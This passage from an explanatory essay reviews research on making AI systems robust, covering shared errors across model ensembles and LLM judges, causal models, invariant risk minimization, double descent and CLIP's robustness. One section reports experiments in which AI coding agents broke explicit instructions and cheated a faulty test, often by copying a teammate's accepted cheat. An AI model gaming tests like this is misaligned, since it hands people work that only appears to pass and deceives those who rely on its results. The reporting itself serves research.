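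Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. So a portfolio of the best models from several companies may be less diverse than a portfolio of mediocre ones, although it will usually be more accurate.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option would attract many models for the same reason that many programmers got the geometry wrong, and this is a real shared cause of error. A mistake in the answer key would also make the best models "wrong" together, but that would exaggerate the danger.

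### Judges that share the mistakes

Developers often use one language model to grade others, and shared errors distort the grades. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge answers 80 correctly, including those 70. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses, the judge will mark 82 of the model's answers as right instead of 70. When Kim and colleagues used models' answers as answer keys, these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

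The natural remedy is a panel of several judges that votes on each grade. Voting corrects mistakes that only one judge makes, but repeats any mistake that most of the judges share. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's grades for each model with known correct answers. For a panel, it is useful to measure how often the judges misgrade the same answer.

Shared judgement also matters when the members belong to different organizations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere, compared with 75 percent if all the firms used the same ranking. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of these rejections are justified because some applicants suit the job badly,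 but an applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason can't count on another firm to correct the mistake.

### Agents that copy one another

The members of a portfolio can also lose their independence while they work. Knight and Leveson forbade their programmers to talk, but agents that work in teams usually read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote test-specific code to pass the faulty test.

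The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| Six neighbours' code, with at least one cheat and no labels | 44% |
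| Six neighbours' code, with no cheat | 2% |

The last two rows come from networks of 256 agents in which Vaid planted one cheater. These rows may exaggerate the effect of neighbours, since some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat. The controlled experiments avoid this weakness by giving agents the same record and changing one feature at a time. In one, adding a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

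Honest members could help, mainly if they spoke up early. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The agents in these teams and networks were copies of one model, so they were hardly a diverse portfolio. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it saw an accepted cheat, so a mixed team might include a member that reports the fault. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an engineer can't assume that a model that resists copying cheats in one setting will do so in another. All the tasks were also programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted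 the first cheat in most of the experiments.

The experiments show that SATzilla's approach is weak when the check is faulty. If 16 agents work separately and each has a 7 percent chance of cheating, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one does. Only a cheat can pass the faulty test, so a system that keeps the first answer to pass will keep a cheat, and running more agents makes this more likely. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would help if those tests don't contain the same mistake.

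### Looking for what the members share

If Dietterich's group had trained ten insect classifiers instead of one and taken a vote, all ten would have had the same 54 categories, so all ten would have misclassified a leaf as an insect. They might have disagreed about which insect it was, and the system could have used that disagreement as an alarm, but no vote could have produced the answer "leaf". A portfolio that included an anomaly detector and a biologist could have identified the leaf.

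In some systems, responding to disagreement is safer than taking a vote because nobody has to know which member is right. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed. But a lack of disagreement can mislead here too. If two programs are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, they disagree in 18 percent of cases and are both wrong in 1 percent. If half of their errors come from a shared cause, they disagree in only 9.5 percent and are both wrong in 5.3 percent. An operator would see about half as many alarms and might conclude that the system had improved.

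Counting joint failures on past cases is the obvious way to detect this, and anyone who builds a portfolio should do it, but it works only for causes of failure that have already occurred often enough to count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the level of reliability that life-critical systems need. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, testing a single copy for that long would take about 114,000 years.

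Hardware engineers look for events that could disable every member of a system at once and change the design to prevent that, and Knight and Leveson thought software needed the same method. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Similarly, three vision networks that use the same camera will all fail if mud covers the lens, whatever their designs, but a radar sensor mounted elsewhere on the car probably won't. An engineer who doesn't know what will go wrong can still list what the members share, such as a sensor, a training set, a specification or a record of one another's work, and separate the members where a joint failure would do the most harm.

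## Do causal models carry over to new situations?

Dietterich's sixth idea is to use causal models, which remain valid under many changes in conditions. Most learned models describe which things tend to occur together, while a causal model also describes what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Dietterich said that causal models are more compact, which tends to make them easier to learn, and that they are easier to move from one setting to another. In his view, the second advantage is why scientists look for causes.

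Causal models can be compact. For example, a table with a probability for every combination of a disease and ten symptoms, each either present or absent, has 2,048 entries. If the disease causes each symptom separately, the same information fits in 21 numbers, which give how common the disease is and how often each symptom occurs with and without it. Whether causal models carry over to new settings is a harder question, and the experiments have mostly been discouraging.

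### A cough and its cause

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have worked in a local mine. A lung disease affects 80 percent of the miners and 20 percent of everyone else. Of the patients with the disease, 90 percent cough, and so do 10 percent of the patients without it. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect:

worked in the mine → lung disease → cough

The clinic could predict the disease from a patient's work history, which is right for 80 percent of patients, or from the cough, which is right for 90 percent. Then a shop starts selling a medicine that stops coughs without curing the disease. If every patient takes it, predicting from the cough would label everyone healthy and be wrong for half of them, while predicting from work history would still be right for 80 percent.

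The medicine is an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Pearl writes this as "do". In the graph, intervening on the cough deletes the arrow leading into it. Before the medicine, a patient without a cough had a 10 percent chance of being ill, so P(disease | no cough) = 0.1. But P(disease | do(no cough)) = 0.5, the share of patients who were ill to begin with, because stopping the cough doesn't cure the disease. A model of what tends to occur together gives only the first number.

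| Change at the clinic | Work-history rule correct | Cough rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Medicine stops 1 cough in 10 | 80% | 86% |
| Medicine stops 1 cough in 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Medicine stops half of all coughs | 80% | 70% |
| Medicine stops every cough | 80% | 50% |
| No patient has worked in the mine | 80% | 90% |

The cough rule performs better until the medicine stops a quarter of all coughs. It also performs just as well if the miners move away, because the disease makes people cough as before.

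The work-history rule still works when anything alters coughing, including influences nobody has thought of. That is the best argument for counting causal models as a protection against unknown unknowns. But the rule doesn't protect against a new cause of the disease, such as a factory that opens next door.

### Moving a result from one city to another

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may apply the result of an experiment in one population to another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a trial of a treatment x in Los Angeles and measure an outcome y in each age group z. They want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. The natural answer is to take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the age groups' shares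 in New York:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The star marks quantities for New York. Suppose 80 percent of younger patients recover with the treatment and 50 percent of older ones do. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are younger, 71 percent recover there. If 40 percent of New Yorkers are younger, the formula predicts 62 percent.

The reweighting formula is valid only for some causal graphs. Suppose the researchers had recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill reflects age but has no effect on recovery. If the cities differ in skill because New Yorkers acquire it earlier in life, their ages may be identical, and the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. Because nobody measured age, the data look the same in both cases, and the researchers need outside knowledge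 of why the cities differ to decide whether to adjust.

A researcher who wants to use the method therefore needs four things:

- a causal graph that holds in both places
- a judgement about which of the graph's mechanisms might differ between them
- the trial's results for each group in the first place
- the make-up of the population in the second place

Pearl and Bareinboim record the second item by adding a marker to the graph for every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism has a marker, nothing carries over. Once the graph is complete, one can calculate whether a result is transportable. They concede that the method requires demanding knowledge, and remark that researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

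Stating assumptions explicitly helps because other people can then dispute them. But the formula corrects only for differences that somebody has marked. If New York's water interferes with the treatment and nobody suspects it, the prediction of 62 percent will be wrong, and the calculation will not show the error.

### Learning what stays the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find stable relationships without a causal graph, which nobody can draw for the pixels in a photograph. Its example is an imagined classifier that has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and so fails on a cow on a beach. Engineers normally shuffle all their pictures together, which discards useful information about how such links vary from place to place. If 80 percent of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90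 percent in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so it is probably not part of what makes something a cow.

The same clue appears in the clinic example. In a town where nobody takes the cough medicine, 10 percent of patients who don't cough are ill. In a town where the medicine stops a quarter of all coughs, the figure is 26 percent. Among miners, 80 percent are ill in both towns.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires data that engineers have sorted into such environments. It looks for a set of features Φ, computed from the input, and a classifier w on top of them that

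minimizes the total error over all environments, on condition that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in each environment separately

That condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. The program multiplies the network's output by a number w, sets w = 1, and checks in each environment whether a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error. If it would, the network is not optimal for that environment, and the penalty rises with the square of the error's slope at w = 1.

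Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that used shape alone could be right at most 75 percent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of cases in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent in the test environment.

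| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Plain training relied on colour and failed when the link between colour and label reversed. Reweighting the training environments, as Group DRO does, would not have helped, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. IRM came close to the accuracy of a network trained on images without colour.

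### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the digits were an easy case. In its model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while the relationship of others, called environmental features, varies between environments. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the ideal one. This happens even with unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more pictures in the same places doesn't solve the problem.

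The reason is roughly that changes in different features can cancel out. Suppose the share of cows on grass rises from 80 to 90 percent from one country to the next, while the share standing near a fence falls from 90 to 80. A score that adds grass and fence has the same average for cows in both countries and looks stable. Each further country rules out some of these accidental combinations. The coloured digits had two training environments and only one environmental feature, but ordinary photographs may have hundreds of such features.

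Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that when the mixture is nonlinear, a network can nearly satisfy IRM's penalty and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor in training, yet act like a network trained in the ordinary way once the environment is different enough. If the environmental correlations reverse, which is the kind of change that motivated IRM, the network's accuracy falls to almost zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a simple setting in which IRM selects the predictor that generalizes worse.

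Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, included it in their large comparison of methods for unfamiliar domains, where plain training did as well as the best specialised methods.

### Sixteen tasks on which causes did worse

IRM's failures could be due to the algorithm. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) instead used causal features chosen by people. It covered 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, such as different groups of people, and some domains are held back for testing.

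For each task, they used published research to sort the features. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking count as causal. Obesity and diet are "arguably causal", since they affect the disease but people with diabetes also change how they eat. High blood pressure is "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, about 42,000 models for the main results.

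Models that used every feature were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. Using only causal features didn't reduce the loss of accuracy between domains, and on seven tasks the models with all features lost significantly less. Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, as a cough is an effect of an illness. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in new domains.

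This result is partly due to how little information the causal models had. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt kept 5 of 7,491 features, and on seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer every time. But the wider set of arguably causal features also never beat the full set. IRM and four related methods did not do better either on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. Programs that try to discover causes from data rarely found any, and one listed the number of weeks a person worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

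Nastl and Hardt also removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random sets of features per task, in case they had misjudged which features were causal. The only notable exception was a task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new domains. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly.

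They point out that social scientists would not be surprised, since causal effects often vary from place to place. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationship with the outcome. In predicting income, place of birth and race shifted a great deal between domains, while many non-causal features hardly shifted at all. Either Nastl and Hardt had mislabelled the features, or unmeasured factors were influencing both the features and the outcome. In a small simulation, the causal model performed better when the effect of the non-causal features was reversed between training and testing, but the model with all features performed better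 when it wasn't.

Their reply explains the result but gives engineers little reassurance, because Nastl and Hardt chose features as a careful engineer would, and those features were still unstable. The reply does clarify what a fair test would need. Salaudeen et al. (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset can reveal an advantage for causal methods only if its misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

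### What an agent must have learned to withstand every change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent can't be robust without causal knowledge, if "robust" means coping with a large enough set of changes.

Their proof shows how to reconstruct a causal model from an agent's decisions alone. At the clinic, suppose a doctor must call each patient ill or healthy without an examination, and does so as accurately as possible. The doctor therefore says "ill" whenever the chance of disease is above 50 percent. An observer who knows nothing about the disease can proceed as follows:

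1. The observer describes a population in which nobody has worked in the mine and some outside event gives the disease to a share q of people, and asks for the doctor's verdict at different values of q.
2. The doctor switches from "healthy" to "ill" at q = 37.5 percent. The chance of disease must be 50 percent at that point, so the observer can work out that 20 percent of people who never worked in the mine are ill.
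3. The observer describes a population of miners in which an outside event cures a share q. The doctor switches to "healthy" at 37.5 percent, which implies that 80 percent of miners are ill.
4. Since putting people in the mine raises the rate from 20 to 80 percent, the mine causes the disease.

If the agent is imperfect, the causal model that an observer infers from its decisions is also imperfect. If the doctor switched at 40 percent in step 2, the observer would estimate 17 percent instead of 20. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the agent's loss when the loss is small, and that the observer may miss very weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change.

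The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the world that determines how well it does. A diagnosis qualifies, but driving a car doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can do without this condition.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe, and with every random mixture of those interventions.
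- The result holds for almost all environments, which excludes a few finely balanced ones.

The agent is also told what has changed. This makes the theorem stronger, because whatever an agent needs to handle announced changes, it also needs to handle unannounced ones. But the interventions only change variables already in the environment. Richens and Everitt note that adding a new variable is not naturally an intervention, so an agent could meet every condition and still not know how to respond to a Onewheel.

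"Learned" also has a narrow meaning here. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores anything like a graph. It also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data can't distinguish "mine causes disease" from "disease leads people to the mine", no learning method can tell them apart without further assumptions.

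### Language models

Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that large models scored very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning causally. Such tests are hard to interpret because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Many documents, for example, describe the effect of smoking on lung cancer.

The theorem suggests a different kind of test that doesn't depend on how a model works inside. A tester could invent a clinic, describe its patients, and ask a language model for a verdict under many different interventions. If all the verdicts fit one graph, and that graph is correct, the model has the relevant causal knowledge for that clinic. The result wouldn't show anything about interventions the tester left out.

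There is also some evidence from an experiment, described by Richens and Everitt, on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions that couldn't have appeared in its training. But Othello has a small set of fixed rules, so this is weak evidence about models of medicine or traffic.

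### Why the theorem and the experiment agree

Nastl and Hardt found no benefit from causal features, and Richens and Everitt proved that robust agents need causal models. Both results can hold because they concern changes of different sizes. The theorem covers arbitrary interventions on every variable, including the medicine that stops every cough. The experiment covers differences between groups of people in ordinary surveys and hospital records. These are more like a medicine that stops one cough in ten, the row of the clinic's table where the cough rule does better. Nastl and Hardt also note that relying on causes gives the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large interventions on the other variables, and in their simulations causal features came out ahead only after a strong shift.

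The two studies also use causal knowledge differently. Nastl and Hardt used it to discard features, whereas an agent with a causal model of the clinic would keep the cough and adjust how much weight to give it. Such a model is most useful when the agent also knows what has changed. Suppose a doctor knows the graph and hears that the medicine now stops half of all coughs. The best rule is then to call a patient ill if they cough or have worked in the mine. This rule is right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for work history alone and 70 percent for the cough alone.

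A few labelled cases from the new setting can take the place of such news. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied the case of an engineer who has plenty of data from the old setting, a handful of labelled examples from the new one, and partial causal knowledge. The engineer uses the causal knowledge to draw up a short list of candidate predictors, then uses the new examples to choose among them. For example, one predictor might use only the causes of skin cancer, and another might add a symptom that may or may not look the same in both populations.

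For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed depends on the margin, the gap in error between the best candidate and the others in the new setting. Apart from constants and logarithms, that number is one divided by the margin, so a margin of 0.01 requires about 100 examples. Simply comparing the candidates' errors on the new examples may take as many as 10,000, which their procedure avoids. When the margin is too small for the number of examples, no procedure can reliably benefit from the list of candidates.

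Causal knowledge helps most after large shifts, which widen the gap in accuracy between the two rules. If the medicine stops every cough, the clinic will need only a few dozen confirmed diagnoses to see that the cough rule no longer works. If it stops just under a quarter of them, the two rules are almost equally accurate, and the clinic would need thousands of diagnoses to learn which is better.

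## Does knowing more make a system more robust?

Causal knowledge helps only with the part of the world an engineer has described, and Dietterich's eighth idea is to describe more of it. No model can include everything, but he closed the address with a hope borrowed from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that in the long run "more knowledge is better than less".

### Knowledge bases and the errors they spread

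In 2016, expanding a model usually meant building a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. The best-known attempt was Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat had been building for decades. Dietterich credited it with some interesting applications and insights, and the company Lucid had licensed it. Tom Mitchell's project, Never-Ending Language Learning, extracted concepts and their properties from web pages. Google had a "knowledge graph" of millions of objects and the relationships between them, and Microsoft, Yandex, LinkedIn and Baidu had built similar networks.

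Dietterich warned that every addition to a model may introduce an error, which inference can then spread, so the larger model may be less accurate than the one it replaced. Suppose a program reading the web adds the false statement "spiders are insects" to a knowledge base about animals. The system would then apply every general fact about insects to every species of spider, producing false conclusions such as that spiders have six legs and antennae.

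Long chains of reasoning make this worse. If 99 percent of entries are true and a conclusion rests on 10 of them, all 10 are true about 90 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. With 50 entries, the figure is about 60 percent.

Dietterich's remedy was continual testing. He admired the use of knowledge bases in web search because people enter millions of queries a day, which lets engineers find and remove errors. Few other applications have so many users who can tolerate a wrong answer, and in a car, a false entry might be discovered through a crash.

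### A cat on a chair

Dietterich also wanted systems to know the same thing in several ways. He took this from Minsky, who held that people don't really understand something if they understand it in only one way. In 1970 Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned to describe an arch, in a toy world of blocks, as two upright blocks with a third lying across them. Minsky pointed out that an arch can also be described by its function, which is to make a child pushing a toy car through it change hands. A program with both descriptions could use the second to recognize an arch that looks odd. Dietterich noted that he would have to imagine being a giant to apply the second description to the giant arch in St Louis.

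He called this multifaceted understanding and thought almost no AI system had it. His example was a program from Berkeley that captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair". The caption was correct, but the program had learned only what sort of picture people label with words like "cat" and "chair". It couldn't locate either object, so it had no information about their usual sizes. It chose "sitting" because people often use that word in captions about cats and chairs.

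The program also had no information about the cat's owner, who may want the chair back and dislike the hair on it, so it couldn't predict that the cat would soon be somewhere else. In the slides for his 2017 talk, Dietterich added that the cat was stopping someone from picking up a book and often did this. A program that picks verbs by how often words occur together would probably also write "sitting" for a cat standing on the chair.

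Dietterich proposed using machine learning to give computers multifaceted understanding through varied experience, such as performing tasks, pursuing goals in conversation and dealing with other agents. He predicted that the greater the variety of tasks a computer learns, "the more robust its knowledge will become". He offered no experiment to support this, but later models have provided a test.

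### Must models stay simple?

Dietterich's objection that a complete model would be undesirable is also an argument against large models in general. It rests on a rough formula:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

In the 2017 slides he called this the fundamental theorem of machine learning and concluded that with little data "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!" The formula is consistent with his call for variety, since a computer that learns a thousand tasks also gets the data from all of them. But if complexity means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the formula implies that a model with many more parameters than training examples should predict badly, even though deep networks of that kind were already predicting well.

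One reason is that the formula summarizes guarantees, which only set an upper limit on the error, so the error can be low even when the limit is high. Another is that making a model larger can reduce its error. As a model grows, its error usually falls at first, then rises as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the sample, and peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. If the model grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this double descent.

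At the peak, only one setting of the parameters fits all the examples, including their noise, and its weights may be enormous. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways. The usual training methods tend to find a fit with small weights, whose predictions vary less between the examples.

The errors in an invented case can be calculated exactly. Suppose a quantity depends equally on 100 independent measurements, plus random noise with 4 percent as much variance as the measurements contribute. An engineer uses 40 examples to fit a linear model to some of the measurements, choosing the smallest weights when more than one set fits the examples perfectly. The table gives the average squared error on new cases, scaled so that always guessing the average gives an error of 1.04.

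| Measurements in the model | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

Up to 38 measurements, the error rises with complexity, as Dietterich's formula predicts. Past 42 it falls, and the largest model is the best. (The usual first fall is missing because no measurement is more informative than any other.)

The result changes if only five of the 100 measurements matter and the engineer knows which five. A model with just those five has an error of 0.05, while the model with all 100 still has an error of 0.67. When data is scarce, a simpler model helps greatly if the engineer knows which measurements to leave out, but choosing the simpler model is a poor rule otherwise.

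### Why smooth models may have to be large

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions a model must be large to be robust. Their theorem is about the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If L is large, a tiny change to a picture may change the model's answer.

Take n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in them should allow, then, apart from constants and logarithms, L is at least

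√(nd/p)

For 784-pixel images, a model with one parameter per example has an L of at least about 28. Lowering L to about 1 takes 784 parameters per example.

The proof works roughly as follows:

1. When inputs have many dimensions and are well spread out, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. (This is the "isoperimetry" in the title.)
2. The chance that one particular smooth function fits n noisy examples is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/L²).
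3. A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p functions that differ meaningfully from one another.
4. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

In a discussion they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer independent ways. If the true number is between 15 and 150, a smooth model needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, networks' accuracy on digits altered by an adversary jumped from about 10 to about 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. The old rule of thumb, one parameter per example, would have given tens of thousands. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model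 would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, the largest networks being trained for robustness had about a billion.

The theorem gives a necessary size, not a sufficient one, so a huge model can still be steep. The requirement doesn't apply if developers stop training before the model begins to fit the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for more general kinds of data, a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples may be enough. Smoothness, like the support vector machine's penalty, protects only against small changes to familiar inputs.

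The 2016 paper's demand for data has held up best, and developers did go on to collect extremely large training sets. Its case for regularization has also held up, because large models work well when something keeps their weights small or their outputs smooth. In 2024 Dietterich listed a bounded Lipschitz constant among the properties he wanted researchers to be able to verify in a learned model. The paper's advice to oversimplify was wrong as a general objection to large models, and it holds only where data are scarce and people know which variables matter.

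### What broad training added

Foundation models are the best available test of Dietterich's prediction about variety. OpenAI trained an early one, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Given a list of category names, CLIP can sort photographs into those categories without further training.

Years of work on special methods had done little to make image classifiers robust to natural changes, such as new photographers, odd backgrounds or sketches instead of photographs. Most classifiers scored about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test pictures, than on the original, although people do equally well on both. CLIP models lost only 6 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on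 ImageNet and on pictures with natural changes.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the captions used in training, the category names used in testing, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. They trained two networks on the same pictures, one with these captions and the other with the usual category labels. The captions brought no extra robustness. The main cause was the variety of CLIP's training pictures, and captions had helped only indirectly, by sparing developers the work of labelling such a varied collection.

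This supports half of Dietterich's prediction. Variety in the data produced robustness, but a second way of understanding the same pictures, through language, contributed little in this experiment.

The gain was also easy to lose. When CLIP's developers fitted a new final layer to its features using ImageNet's labelled photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the changed pictures fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on one collection of artworks and other renditions and 2.8 on sketches. CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers of the same ImageNet accuracy almost disappeared. An engineer who adapted a foundation model to 54 groups of insects might therefore lose some of the robustness that made the model attractive.

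### Robust to what the data contained

The web includes sketches, so CLIP may succeed with them only because it saw many in training. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP models on photographs alone (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" (drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures), and used it to filter a collection of 200 million pictures, at least 16 million of which were renditions. The table compares three models, each trained on 57 million pictures.

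| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap. Photographs did help somewhat, because a model trained on many of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

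CLIP's developers had seen the same weakness in 2021. CLIP got only 88 percent of MNIST's handwritten digits right, less than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels, and a search of its training data found almost nothing that looked like those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on its training data being varied enough to cover everything, an assumption they called naive. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that, outside natural variations of ImageNet, CLIP generally isn't more robust than standard models.

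A larger model of the world therefore helps mainly by turning unfamiliar things into familiar ones. Dietterich's eighth idea was meant to do this, and it is valuable because most of what a system encounters is already known to someone. It also makes robustness hard to measure. ImageNet-C, a test that Dietterich published with Dan Hendrycks in 2019, adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs, but the training data of models trained on the web already includes many blurred and noisy pictures.

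In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) replaced it with six distortions that hardly occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph out of small, unrelated pictures of similar colour, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on 16 kinds of object, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Many models did badly, and scores varied much more than on older tests, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

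That is evidence of generalization, since those models had probably never seen such pictures. But the people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The distorted pictures also showed ordinary objects, so the test measures whether a model can recognize a dog in a strange picture, not how it responds to a new kind of object.

### Able, but not every time

Dietterich warned in 2024 that foundation models' broad knowledge may be unreliable, much as he had warned in 2016 about knowledge bases. An engineer can delete a false entry from a knowledge base, but a foundation model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, with no separate entries to delete.

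*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how unreliable the latest models are on easy questions. It has 544 questions in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each question several times on 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 86 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. Yet each of the five succeeded at least once in every family, so they were usually able to answer the questions they sometimes got wrong. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from about 8 percentage points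 for the most reliable to 80 for the least.

These figures don't show how often a model fails in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to get wrong. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. But small failure rates matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

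Errors in perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This suggests that the models' knowledge of pictures is still shallower than their knowledge of language, though much deeper than that of the Berkeley captioning program, which couldn't find the cat in the picture. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra judges distances between objects in photographs of real scenes better than people do. It correctly answered 85.6 percent of questions about whether objects lie within a given distance, compared with 71.3 percent for people.

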